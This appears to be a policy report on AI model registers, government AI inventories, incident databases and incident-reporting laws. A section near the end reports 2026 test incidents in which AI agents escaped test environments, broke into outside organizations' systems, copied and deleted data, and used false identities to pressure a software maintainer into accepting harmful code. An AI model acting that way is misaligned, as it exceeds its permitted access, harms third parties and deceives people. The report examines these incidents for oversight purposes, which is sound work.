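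China's experience shows that how much a register delays developers depends on what the government does with the filing. In Beijing, officials had reduced the average filing time to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is a long wait in an industry that releases new models every few weeks. But Chinese companies have to wait because they need approval, whereas an EU provider can carry on once it has sent its notification. Developers' fear of delay is therefore a much stronger argument against licensing than against a plain register.

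The government also has to pay for staff who can understand the entries. McKernon and colleagues see a benefit in hiring them, because officials would learn about AI by running the register. They advise against contracting out the work, and cite the US aviation regulator's practice of letting Boeing certify parts of its own aircraft, which investigators later blamed for safety failures.

Developers also worry that a register would leak their trade secrets. Hadfield replies, correctly, that tax offices already hold confidential business information without publishing it. But governments do lose data. McKernon and colleagues mention the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. They suggest a better protection, which is to leave the most valuable details, such as the exact architecture and the location of the hardware, out of the register so that a thief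 would gain less.

Errors in confidential entries would be harder to find because AI developers could not check each other's entries, as French landowners did with their assessments. The register would depend on its own staff to catch mistakes. Publishing a few fields, such as a model's release date and family, would let rivals catch some errors with little commercial harm.

The remaining objection is that registration protects large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford lawyers. High thresholds exempt most small developers for now, and fines based on turnover are less likely to ruin the rest. China's list has also grown almost twentyfold in under three years, so compulsory filing evidently does not stop companies from launching services. However, the list leaves out any companies that gave up, and a company with several services can appear more than once.

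Small developers may have more to fear from the rules that could follow a register than from the register itself. McKernon and colleagues say a register would make possible licences, compulsory off-switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models, though they insist it is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. These uses are part of the case for having a register, so a start-up has reason to doubt that its duties would end with registering. A legislature could reassure start-ups by requiring a separate vote before officials could use the register to decide who may release a model.

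## Public inventories of AI systems in use

Governments also list the AI systems they use, from library chatbots to tools that flag travellers at the border. Many of these lists are public, unlike most of what a frontier-model developer would file, so researchers can test whether two lists of the same systems agree. Governments often call them registers, but most are closer to inventories because an entry neither permits nor forbids a system.

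### What the forms ask and what officials answer

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries. One system can appear in several lists, so this is not a count of systems. Das and Guha count 17 inventories but compare only 16 in pairs, after leaving out the lists of Australia, China and India because they had no downloadable data. Many countries have no list. In an OECD survey that the paper cites, 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area, but only three required agencies to list their uses.

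Each inventory has its own form, so the researchers matched questions by meaning and identified 23 shared fields. For example, they treated "human review required" and "human involved in the final decision" as the same field. Every inventory gives a system's name and the responsible organization, and most give a description, the type of technology and the stage of development.

Very few inventory forms collect the information someone would need to contest a decision. Only the US form covers appeals. Two forms cover risks (the Dutch and the American), two cover the legal basis (the French and the Dutch) and two cover outside evaluation (the French and the American).

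A longer form can be less complete and still record more about each system. The US form has 21 of the 23 fields, but its average completion rate is the lowest of all, at 54.9 percent. Argentina's form has five fields, and officials filled in every one. If every question applied to every system, the US rate would mean an average of between 11 and 12 answers per system, more than twice Argentina's five.

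Inventory forms might grow more alike over time if governments copy existing ones. To test this, Das and Guha compared each pair of forms, dividing the number of fields they share by the number that appear in either. For example, a form with ten fields and one with twelve that share eight have a similarity of 8/14, or 0.57. The average across all pairs was 0.53. Pairs of inventories that began within two years of each other averaged 0.540, and those that began further apart averaged 0.504. A gap this large would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time, so there is no evidence of convergence. However, the test could easily miss a modest trend because it covers only 16 inventories, most of which started at around the same time.

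### Four layers of visibility

Das and Guha explain the differences between inventories with four layers, which they call institutional scope, schema affordances, reporting realization and public representation. Suppose a city uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. If the national list covers only central ministries, the model falls outside its scope. If the list includes cities but its form has no question about how claimants can appeal, the gap is in the schema. If the form has the question but an official leaves it blank, the gap is in reporting.

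In Colombia's inventory, 65.5 percent of systems are in development, while 91 percent of those in the Dutch inventory are in operation. The two inventories may simply have different rules about when a system gets an entry, so these figures alone don't show that Colombia's government is still experimenting and the Dutch government has finished.

The fourth layer is the outcome of the other three, so the framework is most useful for deciding what to fix. A legislature has to widen a scope that is too narrow, the form's designer has to add a missing question, and a supervisor has to follow up with an official who left an answer blank. The researchers recommend a small common core (an identifier, the responsible organization, the stage of development and the date of the last update), with optional modules for subjects such as risk and appeals. This would let readers compare countries without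 forcing every government to use the same form.

### Estimating what both lists missed

For a few countries, Das and Guha could compare a national inventory with a separate list by an international compiler. They generated 490 possible matches from names, descriptions and web links, checked them by hand and confirmed 81. The table shows the four countries that also appear in a European list by Public Sector Tech Watch. Its last column applies a method that ecologists use to count animals. Das and Guha did not use this method.

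| Country | National list | European list | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | About 240 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | About 560 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | About 3,000 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | About 28,000 |

An ecologist who wants to know how many fish are in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the lake. Here the national list is the first catch. Of the 65 Norwegian systems in the European list, 48, or 74 percent, also appear in the national one. If that list therefore covers 74 percent of all systems, the total is 179 / 0.74, or about 240. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives the same answer:

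179 × 65 / 48 ≈ 242

The same calculation for the UK is 133 × 135 / 6, or about 3,000, which would put the national list's coverage at 4 percent. The method depends on three conditions that these lists probably don't meet, so we can't safely conclude that Norway records its systems far better than Britain does.

The estimate depends on the researchers finding every match, and they say they may have missed some, because two lists can describe the same system under different names or in different languages. When the overlap is small, a few missed matches change the estimate a lot. If the British lists shared 12 systems, the estimate would fall to 1,500, and if they shared 30, to 600.

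Both lists would also have to count the same kind of thing. About 41 percent of the entries in the European list, across all its countries, are pilots, whereas almost all entries in the Dutch national list are systems in operation. If a national list does not accept pilots, a pilot in the European list can never have a match, however carefully officials fill in their forms. One list may also enter a chatbot once while another enters it five times, once for each department that uses it. The figure of 28,000 for the Netherlands therefore probably does not count any definite set of things.

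Finally, a system's presence in one list must not affect its chance of being in the other. If the European compilers had copied 30 of their Norwegian records from the national list, only the other 35 would be independent. Of those, 18 would be in both lists, and the estimate would rise from 240 to about 350. Well-publicized systems are also more likely to be in both lists, which makes the estimate too low. If compilers searched for systems that a national list had missed, the estimate would be too high.

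These errors can make the estimates too high or too low, so the estimates cannot serve as upper or lower limits. Italy could check its cadastre against aerial photographs, but software cannot be seen from the air. An auditor could perhaps compare an inventory with the government's contracts and invoices, although this would miss tools that officials had built themselves or used for free.

### Canada's 409 systems

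Canada published its first federal list, the AI Register, in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries for *Bureaucratic Silences*. The entries came from 42 institutions, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. The list does not show whether the other institutions had nothing to report.

About 86 percent of the systems are for government employees, who often use them to summarize documents or search for information. The entries describe at length what each tool can do and how much time it should save. They rarely explain how staff learn to use the tool, how often it makes mistakes or how an official should weigh its output against other evidence. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data practices apply.

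These omissions matter more for some systems than for others. A mistake by a summarizing tool may waste an afternoon, but the border agency's Fuzzy Search helps to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any system in the list, yet its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review a flag before acting on it.

Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa and permit applications, does not appear by name in the list, even though lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it might be listed under another description, but an applicant who searched for "Chinook" would still not find it. If the list and other public documents used the same identifier for each system, the applicant could find the right entry whatever name the department had chosen.

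### The US inventory rewrites itself

The US federal government publishes a new inventory each year, so researchers can follow the same system over time. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped and written over but still shows traces of the earlier text.

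The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The entries have no lasting identifiers, and the 2024 file had no column for them, so it is hard to tell how much of this growth came from new systems. The researchers had to match entries by title and description, and they linked 1,332 between the 2024 and 2025 releases. An entry without a match might be a new system, or an old one that an agency had renamed, merged or split.

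Agencies also answered different questions each year. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Some of these changes helped. In 2023 agencies described their techniques in their own words, and 44 percent of entries named one. By 2025 agencies chose from a fixed list, and 99 percent of entries named a technique. But the 2025 form dropped questions about whether a system could act without direct human involvement and whether its documentation was available for review.

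An agency's own classification of a system decides which questions it has to answer. In 2025 agencies had to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed "high-impact" systems, roughly those whose output can significantly affect people's rights or safety. The researchers could follow 272 systems that agencies had labelled in 2024 as affecting rights or safety. A year later, agencies did not classify 44 of these as high-impact. They had to write a justification for 16 of the 44. The other 28 moved to a category that required none, and agencies gave no reason for 18 of those. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries that required a justification.

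Agencies have little reason to check each other's entries the way French landowners did, because when one agency chooses a lower label, the others don't pay more.

The classifications are not very replicable either. Two Justice Department offices entered PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. The offices might use the scores for different purposes, which could justify different labels. But they belong to the same department and followed the same instructions, so conditions for agreement were about as favourable as an inventory could offer.

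Answers can also disappear from an inventory while a system stays in use. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score included medical conditions, laboratory results and social history, and that the model used race, sex, age and socioeconomic status as inputs. In 2025 it left the questions about data and inputs blank. Nothing in the inventory suggests that the system had changed.

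Two agencies accounted for most of these changes. On four questions that both releases required for the same systems, the Justice Department supplied 89 percent of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 percent of the lost answers. Veterans Affairs later completed its risk-management answers for most of its systems, after a deadline in April 2026. The blanks were therefore partly a matter of when the agency did its paperwork, and a reader of the combined file cannot tell an unfinished answer from a refusal to answer.

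Das and colleagues recommend lasting identifiers, a log of every change to the questions, and a stated reason whenever an agency moves a system across the high-impact line. These would take little work compared with collecting the answers. The researchers had to link entries by hand that each agency could have linked with a number.

### The EU database and the systems that providers exempt

The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is a register in the full sense, because the AI Act requires the entries. It covers systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. A provider that decides its system in one of these areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, must document its reasoning and still register the system, with fewer details.

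In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this second kind of registration, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. There is a reasonable case for this, because registering a system that really is low-risk takes the provider time and gives the public little information. But the provider judges whether its own product is low-risk, and it has an interest in the answer. National authorities can ask to see the provider's reasoning, but only if they know the system exists.

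The Council and Parliament restored the duty to register exempted systems in a provisional deal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The preamble to the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes registration of these systems as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but calls for a simpler form.

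The simplification removed two items from that form. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the law, lists them only as points 7 and 9 of an annex. In the original Act, point 7 was a short summary of why the provider considered the system not to be high-risk, and point 9 was a list of the member states where it was available. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on, but an official who wants to know why the condition applies must now request the full assessment, which a journalist has no power to do. The same explanation was missing when US agencies reclassified their systems.

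The new law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so the duty to register presumably applies to few systems before December 2027, even though the article on registration is not listed in the postponement.

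Even then the database will have gaps. Systems already on the market by the starting date are exempt until their providers significantly change the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until 2030 to comply. Police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section, which may protect investigations but also hides some of the systems with the most power over people.

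### "Dutch Comfort"

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first public lists of municipal AI in September 2020. Within a month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them, arguing that cities would use AI better simply because someone might be watching. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that the lists could make people feel that officials were accountable when they were not. They called this "ethics theater", after the security measures that reassure travellers without making them much safer.

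Cath and Jansen start with what the cities chose to list. The two lists had eight entries in total. Amsterdam's three covered parking enforcement, sorting complaints about public spaces, and searching for illegal holiday rentals. Participation was voluntary, and neither list included welfare or policing, where automated systems had done the most harm. Amsterdam's list also covered only the city's own systems, so it left out commercial scanning cars and police trials of facial recognition on the same streets. While Cath and Jansen were writing, two entries disappeared from the list's front page without explanation.

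They also object that cities register a system only after building it and starting to use it. By then, the list can inform people about the system but gives them no say in whether the city should have it. Registration may even make that question harder to raise, because an entry makes the system look like an ordinary public utility.

Some of this criticism is out of date. The Dutch national list now has 1,507 records and is one of the two with a question about risks. Cath and Jansen themselves called the city lists a laudable first step, and those lists, then less than a year old, had had little time to prove their worth. But lengthening a list does not address their main argument, that publishing information achieves little unless somebody has the time, money and legal standing to act on it.

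The best-known Dutch challenge to an automated system succeeded without a register. Before Amsterdam's list existed, activists, lawyers and a trade union took the government to court over SyRI, an automated system for detecting welfare fraud, and won. The government had disclosed little about how SyRI worked, and this secrecy became an important part of the case against it. A year later, the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

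Evidence that people have used an inventory to challenge a system is more indirect. In the United States, the government's audit office found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it reviewed, and civil-society groups have criticized blank and inconsistent risk labels. The audit office and these groups used the inventories to hold agencies to their reporting duties, which is useful but does not stop a harmful system.

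The closest case to a real challenge concerns the Hurricane Score, a Department of Homeland Security tool that can lead to stricter or looser requirements for people under the department's supervision. In the tool's 2024 entry, the department listed bias as a risk and described a way to contest the outcome. In the 2025 entry, it no longer mentioned bias and said that the law ruled out an appeal. By comparing the two entries, Das and colleagues identified a change that no official had announced. The department retired the tool along with three others in July 2026. Nothing on record establishes why, or whether public scrutiny played a part.

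Someone affected by such a tool would first have to learn that it was used in their case. They cannot learn this from any of these inventories, because the entries describe systems and not individual decisions. A decision letter with the system's identifier and instructions for appealing would be the equivalent of the statement that each French landowner received.

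## Incident databases

An incident database records events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, which a public inventory of AI systems leaves out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists some uses for these records: companies can prevent the same harm from recurring, officials can spot new risks or check whether safety measures work, and insurers can estimate risks. One well-described event may be enough to fix a fault, but an insurer also needs to know how often such events happen. Incident databases are much worse at showing this than at describing individual events.

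### From an event to an entry

On 1 March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the event as number 1543 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020.

An event enters the database only if somebody notices it and makes it public. An ambulance crew will almost certainly notice a driverless car blocking its way, but a job applicant may never learn that a program rejected their application. The database's editors work from published documents that anyone can submit, such as news articles, court filings and company statements. They do not investigate events themselves, so many entries record allegations that no court or regulator has tested.

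An editor then decides whether the event counts as an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to ask. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help to cause the harm? Did the harm happen, or come close to happening? Is the evidence good enough?

To decide whether an AI caused a harm, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Human drivers block ambulances too, but the Waymo car that blocked one would probably not have been in the way without its software. If a company leaks data that it was collecting to train a model, the AI did not cause the leak, so the event does not count.

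A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevents the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the editor records it. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the editor usually does not. This rule excludes many routine errors, but an engineer would probably want to know how often the robot shut itself down.

Next, the editor merges duplicates. If a regulator later investigates the blocked ambulance, the editor adds the regulator's notice to entry 1543 as another source instead of creating a new entry. A single system can produce many separate events with similar causes and harms, so McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a category for them called "variants". They also proposed listing "issues", which are risks that have not yet led to an event, separately from incidents.

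Finally, the editor names the developer, the organization that used the system, the people or things harmed, and the system itself. This is easy for events involving Waymo, which builds and runs its own robotaxis. But lawyers who file a brief with invented citations don't always say which chatbot they used, and editors are not supposed to guess. Anyone who searches for that chatbot's developer will then miss the event.

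Entry 1543 joined the database between May and July, at least two months after the event.

### Three collections

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has automated much of this work. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI program then summarizes each event and classifies it as an incident, a hazard or something else, such as background information.

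The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database counts a near miss as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it would normally be a hazard.

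MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its records from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by severity, cause and type of risk, so that people can look for trends.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public documents, mostly news reports | News articles | The AI Incident Database |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | An AI program | The database's editors |
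| What counts | Harm and near misses | Harm, and hazards that could lead to it | Same as the database |
| Unit of record | An event or a connected series of events | A group of news articles about one event | One database entry |
| Size in 2026 | Entry numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July | About 18,900 incidents and hazards in November | Depends on the database |
| Main bias | What the press covers and editors look for | What the press covers | Same as the database |

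The OECD's collection is more than eleven times as large as the AI Incident Database, partly because it includes hazards. It is also growing much faster. It had about 17,000 entries when the most recent one was from mid-September (OECD 2025), and OECD figures from mid-November show almost 1,900 more. The AI Incident Database's editors added 148 entries in the three months from May to July.

Both collections depend on the press. Atherton and McGregor expect rich countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language reports to be overrepresented. Journalists are less likely to hear about harm inside a private company or in the ordinary work of a government office.

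The entries also depend on what editors choose to research. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has only about 1.6 million people. Most describe AI-generated videos or images of politicians. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. The Kosovo entries record events that the international press had largely missed, but they do not show that Kosovo has an unusual problem with AI, since a similar search in Albania might have found just as many.

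The two collections rely on similar sources, so they probably miss many of the same events. If we estimated their coverage from their overlap, using the capture-recapture method for counting fish, the estimate would therefore tend to be too high.

### Whether two readers give the same answer

An entry is more useful if it says how serious the harm was, but experts often disagree about this. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and classified them under the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

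κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the ratings) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Squaring the difference between two reviewers' ratings makes large disagreements count for much more than small ones. If the reviewers rate an injury 2 and 3, the squared difference is 1, but if they rate it 1 and 4, it is 9. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

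The reviewers' kappa for severity was 0.31, which means their squared disagreement was 69 percent of what chance would produce. They agreed more on the risk level under the EU AI Act, with a kappa of 0.56, but that figure is based on only ten ratings. The severity figure is based on 100 because the reviewers rated ten kinds of harm for each incident.

Language models did about as well as the reviewers on some questions, but four of the eight models did worse than chance at first on the EU risk level. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human agreement on every question. The researchers developed and tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so MIT still needs to test them on others. The model gave the same answer 94 percent of the time when asked repeatedly, but it could be consistently wrong.

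Human coders can reduce errors by checking each other's work. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* describes a separate scheme in which two people from CSET classify each incident independently and other reviewers check their work. The page still includes a warning to expect some mistakes.

Disagreement between reviewers about how serious an event was matters more once the law requires companies to report "serious" harm. A company that decides an event was not serious may be hiding it, or may honestly disagree with the regulator. The regulator will have difficulty penalizing the company if two trained reviewers could also disagree.

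### What companies have to report

A legal duty to report can reveal events that no journalist knows about. The main duties in the EU, California and New York cover quite different events.

| | Article 73 of the EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
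| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | Similar to California's |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
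| Recipient | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No general duty to publish reports | An anonymized annual summary from 2027 | An annual report by the office |
| Start | Few systems before December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU has the broadest trigger for incident reports. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the authority that receives a report must take appropriate measures within seven days, and must also notify the Commission of the incident. But the duty to report applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

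California's trigger is much narrower. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require someone to have been harmed. One of these is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

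California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first summary is not due until 2027, so there is no official count yet. New York's reporting requirement has not started.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that finds a January incident in August can still report it on time, and one that never looks may have nothing to report. A short deadline gives companies no reason to search their own logs and might discourage them from doing so. Legislators could also require periodic searches, which would help regulators judge whether a company that reported no incidents had looked properly.

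*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) recommends combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from citizens. California has adopted part of this idea by requiring its Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public too. Someone outside a company may notice harm that the company has missed or would rather not report.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, which governments could use in their own forms while keeping their own laws. Shared criteria would help officials in Paris and Sacramento recognize when they had reports about the same event. But each law would still require reports of different incidents, so the officials could apply the criteria perfectly and still collect very different sets of reports.

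### Five test incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this prompted the company to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Staff found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

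Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That break-in had happened in January, and the first search had missed the records of it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, detected a separate case on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. It found no resulting harm in the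 real world.

| Who is counting | Anthropic's four break-ins | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|
| The organization that disclosed them | Four incidents, in seven runs | One incident, with 19 actions in 10 runs |
| AI Incident Database | Four entries | One entry |
| OECD monitor | At least two entries for three of the break-ins | At least one entry |
| Article 73 | Probably none | Probably none |
| SB 53 | Probably none | Probably none |

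The AI Incident Database has four entries for Anthropic's seven runs. *Incident 1627* (2026) records four of the runs as one event because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in each. The other break-ins involved different models and targets, so each has its own entry. If the editors had treated all the Claude models as one system, they could have recorded the later break-ins as variants of the first.

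The editors put all of AISI's case into one entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1633*, although it involved models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. They could also have given the attack on the software project its own entry, because Atherton and McGregor's rules allow entries for both a series and one event within it if each is useful separately. Under the same rules, the editors could therefore reasonably have made six entries for the five incidents.

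The OECD monitor's first entry on the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), covers all three. A month later, the monitor added a second entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which covers the same three break-ins and Anthropic's response. A human editor would probably have added the response to the existing entry.

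The monitor also misidentifies who built the models in AISI's case. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the AI to a British government lab, but AISI was only testing it. An official who relied on this summary would write to AISI instead of the developer. The program also classified the case as an incident, but because the attack failed, it looks more like a hazard under the OECD's definition.

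None of the five seems to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. In AISI's case, the model deceived outsiders, not its developer. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four cases. The state would therefore probably have learned about these events from the news, even though the law is meant to inform it about dangerous behaviour by frontier models.

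Article 73 probably would not cover them either, since these were tests and not high-risk systems in use. It is less clear whether Article 55 would. In one break-in, a model copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. The AI Office might treat this as serious harm to property, or as a breach of rights if the data was personal. Whether Anthropic had to report the event would depend on facts about the victim that are not in any public entry.

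### What a regulator could do with these entries

The entries would be most useful to a regulator for showing what the break-ins had in common. The entry for Claude Opus 4.7 and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1629* (2026), about an unreleased research model, both name Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. Anthropic says the same partner built the tests in all four cases. A regulator could ask Irregular which other developers had used similar tests, and perhaps find incidents that those developers had missed.

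The entries would be much less useful for deciding a penalty. They do not name the companies whose systems the models entered, so a regulator could not ask those companies what they lost. The dates are also unreliable. Anthropic did not give exact dates for the first three break-ins, so the editors used 30 July, the day of the disclosure. The fourth happened in January, but the database lists it under the following September.

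The explanation for an incident may also change. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, after a longer investigation, it had concluded that the models were also misaligned. They had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A regulator who closed the case in July would have ordered better test environments and perhaps done nothing about the models.

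Investigators needed the detailed logs to find this out, and no database holds them. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to the logs and to let its employees share confidential information. A regulator without that access would need a legal power to demand it, such as the Commission's power to request documents. The regulator would use the incident entry mainly to work out which documents to request.

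### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose an AI system has 40 incidents in 2 million uses one year and 60 incidents in 6 million uses the next. The number of incidents has risen by 50%, but the rate has halved, from 20 per million uses to 10.

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and AI use grew sharply over the same period. Reports could have risen because AI was becoming more dangerous, because more people were using it, or because journalists were paying more attention.

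The number *N* of recorded incidents depends on the number *U* of uses, the true rate *r* of incidents, and the share *s* of incidents that reach the database.

*N* = *U* × *r* × *s*

The fall from 20 per million to 10 is a fall in the true rate only if *s* stays the same. The next table uses the same 40 and 60 recorded incidents with different values of *s*.

| Share of incidents recorded | True rate in the first year | True rate in the second year |
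|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20 to 50 percent | 100 per million | 20 per million |
| Stays at 50 percent | 40 per million | 20 per million |
| Falls from 50 to 10 percent | 40 per million | 100 per million |

In the last row, the system became two and a half times as dangerous while its recorded incident rate halved. Anyone judging safety from incident counts therefore needs estimates of both how often a system is used and what share of its incidents is recorded. Neither the OECD monitor nor the AI Incident Database provides these estimates.

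The OECD divides the number of incidents by the total number of events in AI news, which partly corrects for the growth in coverage. Its figures show that incidents have fallen as a share of this news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. But this share doesn't measure risk. A wave of news about company stock prices would lower it without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts incidents and hazards into 14 themes and finds that some themes are getting a smaller share of coverage. That could mean the harm has become rarer, or just that journalists no longer consider it newsworthy.

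The test incidents have better denominators because the number of runs is known. In AISI's tests, 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent) included unsanctioned actions. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about 21 percent. The other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of about 3 percent.

In Anthropic's July search, six of 141,006 runs contained a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's tests differed too much from AISI's for the rates to show that Claude behaves thousands of times better when Anthropic tests it. AISI set a particularly hard task, and in some runs an error made the agent think it could not succeed within the rules. Anthropic's total came from a much wider range of tests. A fair comparison would require giving the models the same tasks under the same conditions.

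### What aviation does differently

Accident rates in aviation are meaningful because fatal crashes are hard to hide and airlines know how far their passengers travel. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, whose founders took aviation as a model. The industry also has a way to learn from near misses that nobody outside the cockpit would notice.

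In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no good way to warn TWA's. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no such power, began running the programme in 1976.

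A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts read it, phone the reporter if they need more detail, and remove the names before adding it to a public database. The reporter gets back a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds a violation, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, as long as they sent the report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and they had no other violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which have separate investigations.

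NASA has received more than two million reports and warns against using them to measure how often problems occur. Because the reports are voluntary, a rise could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are more willing to admit them.

AI laws have copied some of this. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized summaries. Reports go to an emergency office rather than to the attorney general, who brings cases against companies, though the office may share reports with other agencies. In the EU, the authority that receives an Article 73 report can also take action against the company, the same arrangement that made American pilots reluctant to report.

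AI incident reporting largely lacks protection from penalties. California forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but this does not give companies a reason to report their own mistakes. The laws also focus on serious harm, whereas aviation learns a great deal from near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but its editors can record only those that somebody has made public.

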